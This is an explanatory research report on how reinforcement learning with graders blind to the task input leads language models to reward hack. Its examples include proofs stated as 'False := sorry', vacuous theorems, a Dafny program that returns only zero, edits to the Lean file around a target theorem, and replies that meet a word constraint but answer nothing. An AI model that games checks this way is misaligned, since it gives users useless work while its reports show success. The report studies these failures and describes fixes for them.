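# What reinforcement learning rewards when the grader cannot see the task input

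## How a grader's view of the task shapes what is learned

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, to make it better at math, programming or following instructions. The grader, which assigns the scores, can be a person or another model, but it is often a short program. Some of these programs read only the model's output, not the user's request.

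*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training run with such a program. The request was for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution, the uprising of 1911–1912 that ended imperial rule in China, with no word repeated more than four times. The program checked only the repetition limit. The model wrote one word, "China", and earned the full score of 1.0, the same score a complete chapter within the limit would have earned. That word would also have passed if the request had been for a soup recipe. A chapter is hard to keep within the limit, because ordinary English prose uses words like "the", "and" and "of" more than four times within a paragraph or two.

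Researchers have used graders that cannot see the task input to train models on at least seven kinds of task. The results range from total collapse to gains in mathematics when only format was rewarded. A model trained this way therefore does not always learn to ignore the task. Much depends on how hard it is for an honest answer to pass.

### Training on a score

The *task input*, x, is everything the model is given, such as a question, a document, an image, or a problem statement. The *output*, y, is its response. The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution π(y|x) over outputs given an input, and the *reward* is the number the grader assigns. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program grades the outputs without human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual grading methods: matching a known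 answer, running code against tests, and checking constraints such as output format.

A common algorithm for this training is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each input, it samples a group of outputs from the current policy and scores them all. It then computes each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a well-known reasoning model with groups of 16 outputs. If one of the 16 passes a pass/fail check, its advantage is the square root of 15, about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, and by the same amount whether it was a fine piece of history or the word "China". If all 16 pass,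 or none do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Most versions of the method add a restraint. The engineers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the *reference policy* π_ref, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The charge is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Training then aims to maximise

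E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E denotes the average over inputs and outputs. The *KL penalty* can be very light. In the DeepSeek-R1 run β was 0.001, and every 400 steps the engineers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, so that even the anchor moved.

*Reward hacking* is gaining reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward stands for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compression. A grader reduces a complex human aim to a number, so behaviours of very different worth can get the same score, and training then cannot distinguish between them.

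### What the grader receives

A grader that compares the output y with the task x computes a reward r(x, y). An *input-blind grader* computes r(y), a score that depends on the output alone. A compiler is one example, since it accepts or rejects a text by the rules of its language. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model rewarded by a compiler alone soon gave the same irrelevant statement for every problem.

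A *partly blind grader* receives something derived from the task, but never the task itself. The program that passed "China" is one example. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) define such a grader formally in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They divide the user's prompt into a request and constraints c₁ to cₙ, and give each constraint a checker vᵢ that returns 1 if the output y satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the checks, (1/n) Σ vᵢ(cᵢ, y), which does not include the request.

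Graders often see only part of the task, and much of this partial blindness is harmless. The DeepSeek-R1 run combined two rewards with equal weight. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags, which is an input-blind test. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with an answer key, or ran code against prepared tests, and neither requires the grader to read the problem. An answer key contains little of a mathematical problem, but it is enough to deny reward to a model that always answers 7, except where the key is also 7. How much of the task the grader sees matters less than whether what it sees lets it distinguish a *faithful output*, which does the task, from an *input-ignoring output* (or *empty output* for short), which would be the same whatever the task had been.

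| Case | What the grader receives besides the output | Kind of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checkers | Nothing | Input-blind |
| Instruction-following checkers | The constraints, without the request | Partly blind |
| Format and length rewards | Nothing | Input-blind |
| Agreement with the majority answer | The model's other answers to the same input | Partly blind |
| Code tests and rule-finding tasks | A fixed set of tests or examples | Partly blind |
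| Learned reward models and model judges | The whole input, which may barely affect the score | Blind in effect, if at all |
| Image tasks | For generated pictures, nothing of the caption; for questions about pictures, the text without the picture | Input-blind or partly blind |

A majority-vote grader does not take the question as input, but the answers it counts are the model's responses to that question, so the reward still depends on the question indirectly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. A learned reward model does take the task input x, but whether its score changes with x has to be tested, because the formula alone doesn't show this.

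### What a blind reward leaves open

If an input-blind reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and we ignore the KL penalty, any policy whose outputs always pass is optimal, because no policy can average more than 1. A policy that writes the same passing output for every input is therefore optimal. So is a policy that reads each input closely and answers it well, provided that all its answers pass, and so is any mixture of the two. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, observe more generally that when a grader makes errors, expected reward depends on the total probability that an output passes, regardless of how much of that probability is on correct outputs and how much is on wrong ones.

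A grader that reads the task gives less reward to an answer to some other question. A grader that cannot see the task does not, so it puts no pressure on the model to answer what the user asked. If the model already does so and its answers pass, the reward does not change that behavior. It discourages answering the user's question only when faithful outputs pass less often than empty ones.

The KL penalty fits into this picture neatly, because the penalised problem has an exact solution. For each input the best policy is

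π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is a short piece of algebra: for a given input, the penalised objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and that divergence is zero only when the two coincide.

The reweighting factor, exp(r(y)/β), does not contain x, so it boosts the same outputs by the same amount whatever the task. In π*, the output depends on the input only through the reference policy, which reflects what the model could do before this training began. Two outputs that both pass keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. At β = 0.001, a pass multiplies an output's weight by e^1000, which leaves failing outputs with almost no probability and makes π* effectively the reference policy restricted to outputs that pass. Mroueh derived the counterpart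 for GRPO, where the exponent contains the group-normalised reward. The size of the boost then varies with how often the policy passes on a given input, but the same outputs are boosted for every input.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the probability that a good response to request x under constraints c is the particular text y into two factors, how well y meets the constraints and how plausible y is as an answer to x alone. The checkers approximate the first factor, but the reward has no term for the second. The KL penalty partly makes up for this, since π_ref favours plausible answers. Its effect is small at a β of 0.001, which is also the value in their own experiments, because one unit of log-probability under the reference policy then counts for only a thousandth as much as a pass.

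### A worked example with two classes of output

The optimum says where training would end if it ran perfectly. To see the direction of travel, it helps to follow the competition between faithful and empty outputs step by step. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat GRPO as a kind of natural selection among types of output. One of their update rules, simplified to act on whole classes, is

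p_k ← p_k · exp(η · mean reward of class k),

after which all the shares are rescaled to add up to one. Here p_k is the share of the policy's outputs that belong to class k, and η is the step size.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of outputs are empty at the start and always pass, while the other 99% are faithful and pass 4% of the time. Faithful outputs might pass this rarely if the task is to write a chapter that uses no word more than four times. With η = 1, each update multiplies the ratio of empty to faithful outputs by e^(1 − 0.04), or about 2.6. The empty share rises to about 55% after five updates and 99% after ten.

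Over the same ten updates, the share of outputs that both do the task and pass falls from 4% to about 0.03%, while the average reward climbs from 0.05 to 0.99. An engineer who watched only the reward curve would think the training was very successful.

If both classes instead have the same pass rate, whether 100% or 4%, their shares grow by the same factor. Rescaling cancels that growth, so empty outputs stay at 1% however long training runs. If the gap is reversed, so that faithful outputs always pass and empty ones pass 4% of the time, empty outputs fall to about one in 12,000 after five updates. The grader never reads the input in any of these cases.

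Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in continuous time. They divide outputs into good and bad and define J as the pass rate of the good ones minus that of the bad. If p is the share of bad outputs, then in their model

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right apart from J is positive or zero, so the sign of J alone decides whether bad outputs die out, take over or drift. In the example J is 0.04 − 1, or −0.96. They tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while deliberately corrupting the verdicts of the grader. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The equation also corrects the example on one point of timing. The factor p²(1 − p)² is tiny when p is 1%, so under plain GRPO a rare empty output would take longer to get going than ten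 brisk updates suggest.

### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is learning within a class. The rule above assigns every faithful output the class average of 0.04, as if passing were pure luck. If the policy can instead tell which faithful outputs pass, and the same exponential update applies to each output separately, a faithful output that passes gets the same boost as an empty one. With the same starting figures, the empty share then reaches 18% after five updates and levels off near 20%, because the passing outputs started as one part empty to about four parts faithful and the updates don't change that ratio. The KL-regularised optimum has the same empty share when β is very small.

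The same blind grader and starting figures can lead to 99% empty outputs or 20%, depending on how readily the model learns to write faithful outputs that pass. Moya and colleagues cover both outcomes with a general condition based on the hacked share, the fraction of passing outputs that are wrong. Correctness falls while reward rises when the loss from a growing hacked share outweighs the gain from more outputs passing. In the class-level version, the hacked share climbs from 20% to more than 99.9%. In the output-level version, it stays at 20%, and the proportion of outputs that do the task and pass rises from 4% to about 80%. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two, though writing a chapter of history with four uses of "the" takes much longer to learn than writing "China", which takes no skill.

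In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that passed every correct answer and also any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly worked the sum properly. Performance stalled below its potential because almost every output now passed, which left little training signal, but it did not collapse. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Both words guaranteed a pass, but the model could add "Certainly" and still work the sum, while "python" brought with it a way of answering that replaced the arithmetic.

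The same paper found that a checker's error rate at the start of training does not determine the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer initial errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. This is evidence against measuring J once, before training, and relying on that value. Pass rates change as the policy changes, so the gap that matters is between the outputs the model is producing at the time.

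This account also leaves out exploration. A multiplicative rule cannot raise a share of zero, so an empty output that the model never tries will never take over, however highly the grader would reward it. If empty outputs have a frequency of 1%, about one in seven groups of 16 contains at least one. The random fluctuations that Rad and colleagues describe shrink only with the square root of the group size, so when pass rates are equal, the shares hold steady on average but may drift in any single run. Within the class whose share is growing, their equations concentrate probability on whichever member was most likely at the start, so a policy that has shifted to empty outputs should tend to settle on a single stock phrase.

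Training can also change a model when every kind of output passes equally often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies this case, using coin tosses to decide the reward. Task performance could still improve, depending on the starting model and the information in the prompt. A gap of zero between pass rates means that the reward doesn't favor any kind of output, but other features of the training still can.

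Finally, the example follows a single input, while a real network uses the same parameters for all inputs. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats a related problem, in which a model may decline to answer and is penalized for errors. Like producing an empty output, declining is possible on every input. The paper proves that a policy with a separate parameter for each prompt does not collapse. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy learns to answer when that has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and to abstain otherwise. Collapse on all inputs seems to require shared parameters, through which a habit learned on hard inputs can spread to easy ones. Input-blind grading probably makes this worse, because the same empty output passes on every input and is reinforced by the whole training set, while faithful outputs are reinforced one input at a time.

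### The prediction

With these corrections, the model still makes the testable prediction that collapse should depend on the gap in pass rates between empty and faithful outputs, not on blindness itself. If empty outputs pass far more often, and the model being trained has no easy way to make its faithful outputs pass, training should push it towards empty ones even if the grader sees a good part of the task. If faithful outputs pass about as often as empty ones, a grader that sees none of the task should do little harm. If blindness itself were the cause, input-blind graders would usually ruin training, and partly blind graders would do less damage in proportion to how much of the task they see.

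*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an early test in programming, reports a preregistered study of test suites that passed some wrong programs but on average passed correct ones more often. Theory predicts that wrong programs should not multiply under such a grader, and they did not. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these clustered on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand. A grader can favour correct programs on average across a training set but favour wrong ones on particular tasks within it.

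## Formal proof checkers that never read the original problem

The clearest test of that prediction comes from compilers for formal mathematics, which don't receive the task input. *Autoformalization* means translating mathematics from ordinary words into a language that a computer can check. The input is a problem in English, and the output is a theorem statement in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers need many such statements to train theorem-proving models, and experts who can write them are expensive.

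The Lean compiler checks that a statement follows the grammar of the language, that every name in it refers to something defined in the file or in Mathlib (Lean's mathematical library), and that the parts fit together, so that a function of complex numbers receives a complex number. A theorem normally needs a proof as well. A translator is only asked for the statement, so it writes the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go, and Lean lets the statement through. The sum 1 + 1 = 2 becomes

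`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := sorry`

and this compiles. So does the same line with a 3 in place of the 2, because 1 + 1 = 3 is a well-formed claim and "sorry" waives the question of whether it is true. A grader built on this check ignores both the English problem and the truth of the statement.

### Training with and without a judge

Huang and colleagues built their system, FormaRL, around a second check that compares the output with the original problem. They trained it on the English text of 859 problems, without the reference translations. Of these, 488 came from miniF2F (school and competition mathematics) and 371 from ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). An output earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it had exactly the same conditions and conclusions as the English problem, and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO, using groups of four outputs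 and no KL penalty.

After training with both checks in place, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct translated 26.15% of ProofNet problems acceptably on its first attempt, up from 4.04%. On textbook problems from outside the training set, its rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. The same model reached only 18.87% on ProofNet after conventional training on about 25,000 worked translations.

The team then removed each check in turn and tested the resulting models on ProofNet.

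| Reward during training | Output compiles | Judge finds it consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Compiler and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

One ProofNet problem concerns a function f that is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) on an open set, and asks for a proof that f is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The compiler-only model answered with its stock statement:

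`theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry`

The long word is a label that Lean does not interpret. The claim itself is "False", Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof. The label would suit a nearly identical ProofNet exercise about the real part of f, so the only trace of complex analysis is in the label, where it could not affect the score.

The model settled on this statement so quickly because of the gap in pass rates. Before training, Qwen models of this size produced code that compiled on 2% to 7% of ProofNet problems, while "False := sorry" compiles every time. These rates are close to the invented figures in the worked example, and the model collapsed as the gap predicts. Faithful translations mostly fail to compile because they use the wrong names. GPT-4o preserved the meaning of the twin exercise, for example, but wrote `is_open` where the current library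 has `IsOpen`, so the compiler rejected the translation. Its translations compiled on only 4.04% of ProofNet problems. With no KL penalty, nothing else in the objective favoured a faithful attempt over the stock statement.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* reports the same weakness in a separate project, where rewarding only successful compilation led to "semantically vacuous" statements. To address this, the paper combines the compiler's result with measures of meaning, such as comparison with a reference translation, and keeps a KL penalty to guard against collapse.

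The judge-only model failed in the opposite way. It copied the wording of the problem into invented names such as `holomorphic_open_omega` and `Re_constant`, which are not defined in Lean. The judge approved 74.66% of these outputs, a higher rate than for the model trained with both checks, despite instructions to reject statements "in a weird format". The outputs depended heavily on the task input but were still useless. A grader that sees the task can reject irrelevant answers, but a model can still earn its approval by repeating the question.

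### How far the judge can be trusted

The compiler cannot detect a wrong translation that compiles, so the repair depends on the judge's accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured the judge's *recall*, the share of correct translations it accepts, on the reference translations in the two collections. They measured its *specificity*, the share of wrong translations it rejects, on statements they had deliberately altered using a language model.

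| Judge | miniF2F recall | miniF2F specificity | ProofNet recall | ProofNet specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, used in training | 88.52% | 98.57% | 76.82% | 93.53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used in evaluation | 87.29% | 92.22% | 78.59% | 79.68% |

Both judges do worse on the harder mathematics, and even small error rates matter over repeated attempts. If Qwen rejects 79.68% of wrong ProofNet translations and its errors are independent, it has only a 16.25% chance of rejecting all of eight wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning involves many attempts, and it reinforces the wrong ones that the judge accepts.

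Another problem with the recall figures for ProofNet is that many of the reference translations are wrong. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in the published Lean 4 versions, or 31.8%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been correct rejections. The finding also suggests that the judge is more lenient than its specificity implies. If FormaRL's copy of ProofNet had the same faults, only 68.2% of the references were right, yet DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.82%. It must then have accepted at least a quarter of the faulty references, compared with 6.5% of the deliberately altered statements, probably because human translators' unintentional mistakes are harder to spot than deliberate ones.

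To check whether the trained model had learned to fool the judge, the team reviewed by hand 100 outputs from FormaRL and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier system trained on worked examples. Among FormaRL outputs that compiled, the human reviewers accepted 38.8% and the Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both systems, so training against a judge had not visibly widened the gap. The team concluded that it had no evidence of reward hacking, which is reasonable, although samples of 100 could miss a modest effect. By the human standard, more than 60% of FormaRL's compiled translations were still wrong.

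On the textbook problems, a second FormaRL model, built on DeepSeek-Math-7B, led RAutoformalizer by 8.6% to 6.2% when Qwen was the judge, but only by 5.4% to 5.1% when the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which was also used in training. If the model had learned DeepSeek-V3's weaknesses, one would expect its lead to be larger under that judge. DeepSeek-V3's scores also make the improvement on unfamiliar problems look much smaller.

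### Vacuous statements

The FormaRL paper's example output from training with both checks also has a serious defect. It translates the same problem about the imaginary part and looks like mathematics, with one hypothesis that f is holomorphic, another about Im(f), and the conclusion that f is constant. But the first hypothesis, read literally, requires every set of complex numbers to be open, which is false. The second requires only that equal values of f have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function. Because the first hypothesis can never hold, the theorem is vacuously true and would remain true with any other conclusion.

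Logicians call such a statement *vacuous*. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term in formal verification to work from 2001 on properties that pass a check because their "if" part is never satisfied. A vacuous statement can closely resemble the problem, so it is much harder to catch than "False := sorry". Requiring a real proof rules out "False", which nobody can prove, but not a vacuous theorem, which is often the easiest kind to prove because anything follows from contradictory hypotheses.

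*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The original problem was about an infinite word with a given minimal period. The Lean version mistranslated "minimal" and so implied that the word does not repeat with period 0. But every word does, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem without any combinatorics. The Lean compiler made no error. The maintainers of CombiBench have since corrected the statement.

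A language model that compares the translation with the original can miss such faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that formalized an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals from a reference work on mathematical functions. A model translated the Lean version back into words, and the judge model rated it faithful, but a later review of the proof showed that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. The project now runs a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

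Other vacuous statements are simpler. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists theorems whose entire conclusion is "True", and files that define the central concept as "True", which hides the fault in a definition rather than in the theorem itself. Developers have screened for vacuous statements since at least *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), which discarded statements with inconsistent hypotheses or poor quality before training on the remaining 712,073.

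### Programs that meet a weak specification

Program verification has the same problem even though it always requires a proof. In the programming language Dafny, a method carries a formal *specification*. Its "requires" clauses state what the method may assume about its inputs, and its "ensures" clauses state what must be true of its result. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, which is a far stronger guarantee than ordinary unit tests give. But the verifier is still what this report calls a partly blind grader, because it checks the code against the specification and does not read the English description of what the program is for.

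Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks, each with a description, a specification and a method for the model to fill in. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Any output that changed the specification or used a command that turns off verification also earned 0. Training again used no KL penalty. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

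Some of that reward came from programs that did not do the task. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification said only

`ensures result >= 0`

and the model's whole program was

`result := 0;`

The verifier had no information about packing cowbells, and it accepted zero because zero is not negative. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required farm area, and the model called it. Tan counts this as an exploit too, but it is milder because the program returns the right answer. It still doesn't show that the model can work out a solution itself.

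The constant 0 works in fewer cases than "False := sorry", because it passes only where the specification is weak enough. Where it does pass, it is much easier to verify than an honest solution, which may need a loop. The verifier usually needs extra annotations to prove anything about a loop, but none for a constant. Tan looked closely at only the five held-out tasks whose outputs the software had logged, so the share of the 0.581 that came from weak specifications is unknown.

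To fix this, Tan changed the tasks and left the verifier alone. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of them, but only 196 of the 677 from the source of the original training tasks. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much hacking occurred in the first run, because the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different output format. A later run, which used a larger model and allowed up to four attempts with the verifier's error messages, raised the share of filtered tasks solved from 9.7% to 31.1%.

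Weak specifications are common in automatically generated data. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a dataset for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, had conditions that were always true. It filtered the tasks by having a language model vote five times on each, and kept 67.

### Models that write their own specifications

A model can exploit the checker more easily if it writes the specification itself. In *specification synthesis*, the model is given a finished program and must add clauses that describe what it does. Every program satisfies the clause "ensures true", so the model can write that clause without reading the program and still pass. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for passing the Dafny verifier learned to write weak specifications that passed trivially.

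The verifier in this case receives the whole task, because the program is part of what it checks. But it checks only whether the program obeys the specification, not whether the specification excludes things the program would not do, so it cannot distinguish a good specification from an empty one.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing test. It runs each program on sample inputs, records the true outputs and has a language model propose wrong ones. For example, a method that finds the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] returns 5, so a good specification should reject 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100. One that also requires the result to be an element of the list rejects all three.

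The reward has four parts: 0.05 if the system can extract code from the output, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the wrong answers that the specification rejects. Vacuous clauses such as "ensures true" or "requires false" reduce the entire reward to zero. Without this rule, "ensures true" would get 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would get 0.20, so training would reward the model for giving up on describing the program.

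In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the wrong-answer tests, one half of the reward, lowered the average share of wrong answers rejected from 22.24% to 19.11%, and fewer programs verified. Removing the other half, the reward for verification, raised the share rejected to 29.42%, but fewer outputs verified than before reinforcement learning began. A specification that rejects nearly everything scores well on the wrong-answer tests, but it is worthless if it also rejects what the program does.

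The run without wrong-answer tests did not collapse as the compiler-only FormaRL model did. It scored 19.11%, still above the 17.80% from before training. One likely reason is that the experiment removed only the tests and kept the rule against vacuous clauses. Another is that when one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies on the called method's specification and ignores its code. An empty specification in one method can therefore make the rest of the program impossible to verify, so empty outputs pass less often without any change to the grader.

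Partial credit is hard to avoid, because a strict pass/fail reward often provides no training signal. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write program specifications in Lean. No output passed every stage in 37% of the groups of outputs for the larger model and 47% for the smaller. Staged rewards gave outputs different scores in more than 85% of those groups. But each stage also lets a model earn reward without finishing the task, so the system needs a separate rule to block each shortcut, including one against `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

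### Changing the file around a theorem

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes problems that arose while training a 560-billion-parameter model to prove given theorems in Lean. Fixing the theorem statement seems much safer, since the model can neither choose an easy claim nor leave out the proof. The grader checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem's text was unchanged. The model could edit the rest of the file, because legitimate proofs often need helper lemmas and extra imports.

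The meaning of a theorem's text depends on the definitions around it and on Lean's settings. A model that controls these can leave the text unchanged and still avoid proving what it was supposed to mean. At about step 80 of training, the pass rate surged. The engineers investigated, found several loopholes of this kind, and wrote a program that parses the whole file and checks it for forbidden changes. They resumed training from step 80 with the stricter grader. To compare the two versions of the model, they had each attempt 1,024 training problems.

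| Checks passed | Old grader, step 100 | Repaired grader, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Rest of the file also legitimate | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The repaired model looks much worse than the hacked model by the old standard but is much better by the full standard. The check on the theorem's text caught only 4 of the hacked model's 1,003 files that compiled, and the new check rejected 713 of the remaining 999. The repaired model still had the habit after 16 steps of training under the stricter grader. Of its proofs that passed the first two checks, 29% failed the third, compared with 71% for the hacked model.

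## Instruction-following checkers that test constraints but not the request

A short program cannot judge whether a chapter of history is good, but it can count the words, look for a keyword or confirm that the text contains no commas. Developers use such programs both to rank language models and to train them. These checkers have more information about the task than the Lean compiler does, because they are given the constraint the user set. But a reply can meet that constraint and still be useless, as when one checker gave full marks to a chapter consisting only of the word "China".

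### From benchmark to reward

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, established this approach with the IFEval benchmark. They wanted to avoid the cost of human raters and the biases of model judges, so they chose 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. To build the 541 prompts, they appended one to three of these instructions to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

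Each checker takes the response and the instruction as input, but not the base request. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. Any shorter reply passes, whether it names the right person, the wrong person or no one. One of the 25 instruction types asks the model to repeat the request before answering, so its checker does need the request's text, but only to check that the copy matches. This design was reasonable for a test of one narrow skill in 2023, because no one had yet trained models on the checkers and a model had little reason to skip the answer.

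By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They wrote 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to real user requests to make IFBench, a 300-prompt benchmark. Leading models initially scored below 50%. The leaderboard at Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now shows a top score of 83.3%.

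The same team released IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraint types for training, each with its own checker. They took instructions from a public training set, attached up to six constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to each, and trained models with GRPO. The reward is a weighted sum of the checks. Annotators had confirmed by hand that each constraint in the benchmark suited its request, but for the much larger training set the team used a list of constraints that contradict each other. That list doesn't catch a constraint that fits its request badly. One training-style prompt combines a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with requirements for at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", and the keywords "physical" and "shoulder".

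### Early warnings

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", already used constraint checkers as rewards. The developers made about 15,000 prompts by adding IFEval constraints to ordinary requests, and gave a reward of 10 for a pass. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the model met constraints with text that had no meaningful content. At β = 0.1, most of the published sample replies stayed on the subject, but when one prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs separated by asterisks, the model replied with the words "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5". Because the reward for a pass was 10, a β of 0.1 restrained the model only as much as 0.01 would have with a reward of 1.

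The developers dealt with this mainly by picking a good checkpoint. The 8-billion-parameter model they released improved only from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval, and its general chat performance did not suffer. Some runs reached 84.8% but tended to do worse on other tests.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained much harder on constraints alone. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, before its reinforcement learning, they raised its score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies to general chat requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 rated replies against the prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher ratings to those from before training. In the flower shop example, the overtrained model never worked out the profit. It repeated "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview"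 in bold type until the reply was long enough.

To fix this, the researchers added a learned reward model that rates the whole reply. If a reply earned any reward from the checkers, a rating above a threshold added 1 to that reward, and a lower rating subtracted 0.5. After 1,100 steps, the AlpacaEval score was 31.6, which recovered most of the loss. The IFBench score was 30, which kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained with checkers alone. This trade-off leaves it unclear how much of the original gain came from replies that anyone would want.

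### High scores from released models

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in frontier models. They asked three judge models to rate IFBench replies from 1 to 10 on how well they answered the request, ignoring the constraint. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to give an explanation that contained exactly five numbers. Its entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave it full credit, but the judges' ratings averaged 2.00. Without the constraint, the same model wrote an explanation that averaged 9.33.

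Across the frontier models, higher constraint satisfaction tended to go with lower response quality. All the models tested without constraints answered well, and those with the highest satisfaction scores lost the most quality when a constraint was added. Some loss is expected, because an awkward rule often makes an answer worse, but that does not account for a reply with no explanation in it. The models also differ in many ways, so this pattern cannot show that training on checkers caused it.

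The OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison because their developers released versions from successive training stages. Yoon and colleagues compared three models before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had just finished *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. After reinforcement learning, all three models satisfied more constraints but answered the request less well.

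However, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFBench score from 28.3 to 41.6 and also slightly raised its AlpacaEval score, from 50.6 to 52.1. The two findings are compatible if the model answers badly only when a prompt contains a constraint of the kind it trained on. The developers had mixed constraint prompts with mathematics, code and general chat, and used a judge model for some of the rewards, which probably protected ordinary conversation. A developer could therefore check chat quality, see no decline and miss the problem.

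Training on constraints alone also seems to harm other abilities. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained for 1,400 steps on constraint checks with no KL penalty. It became much better at following constraints but worse at mathematics and reasoning. The developers then trained a third model to imitate this one on constraint prompts and the earlier model on everything else, which kept most of the gain without the losses. The report cites protection against reward hacking as a reason for using fixed checkers instead of a learned reward model. A fixed checker can reliably count the commas in a reply, but it cannot detect whether the reply addresses the request.

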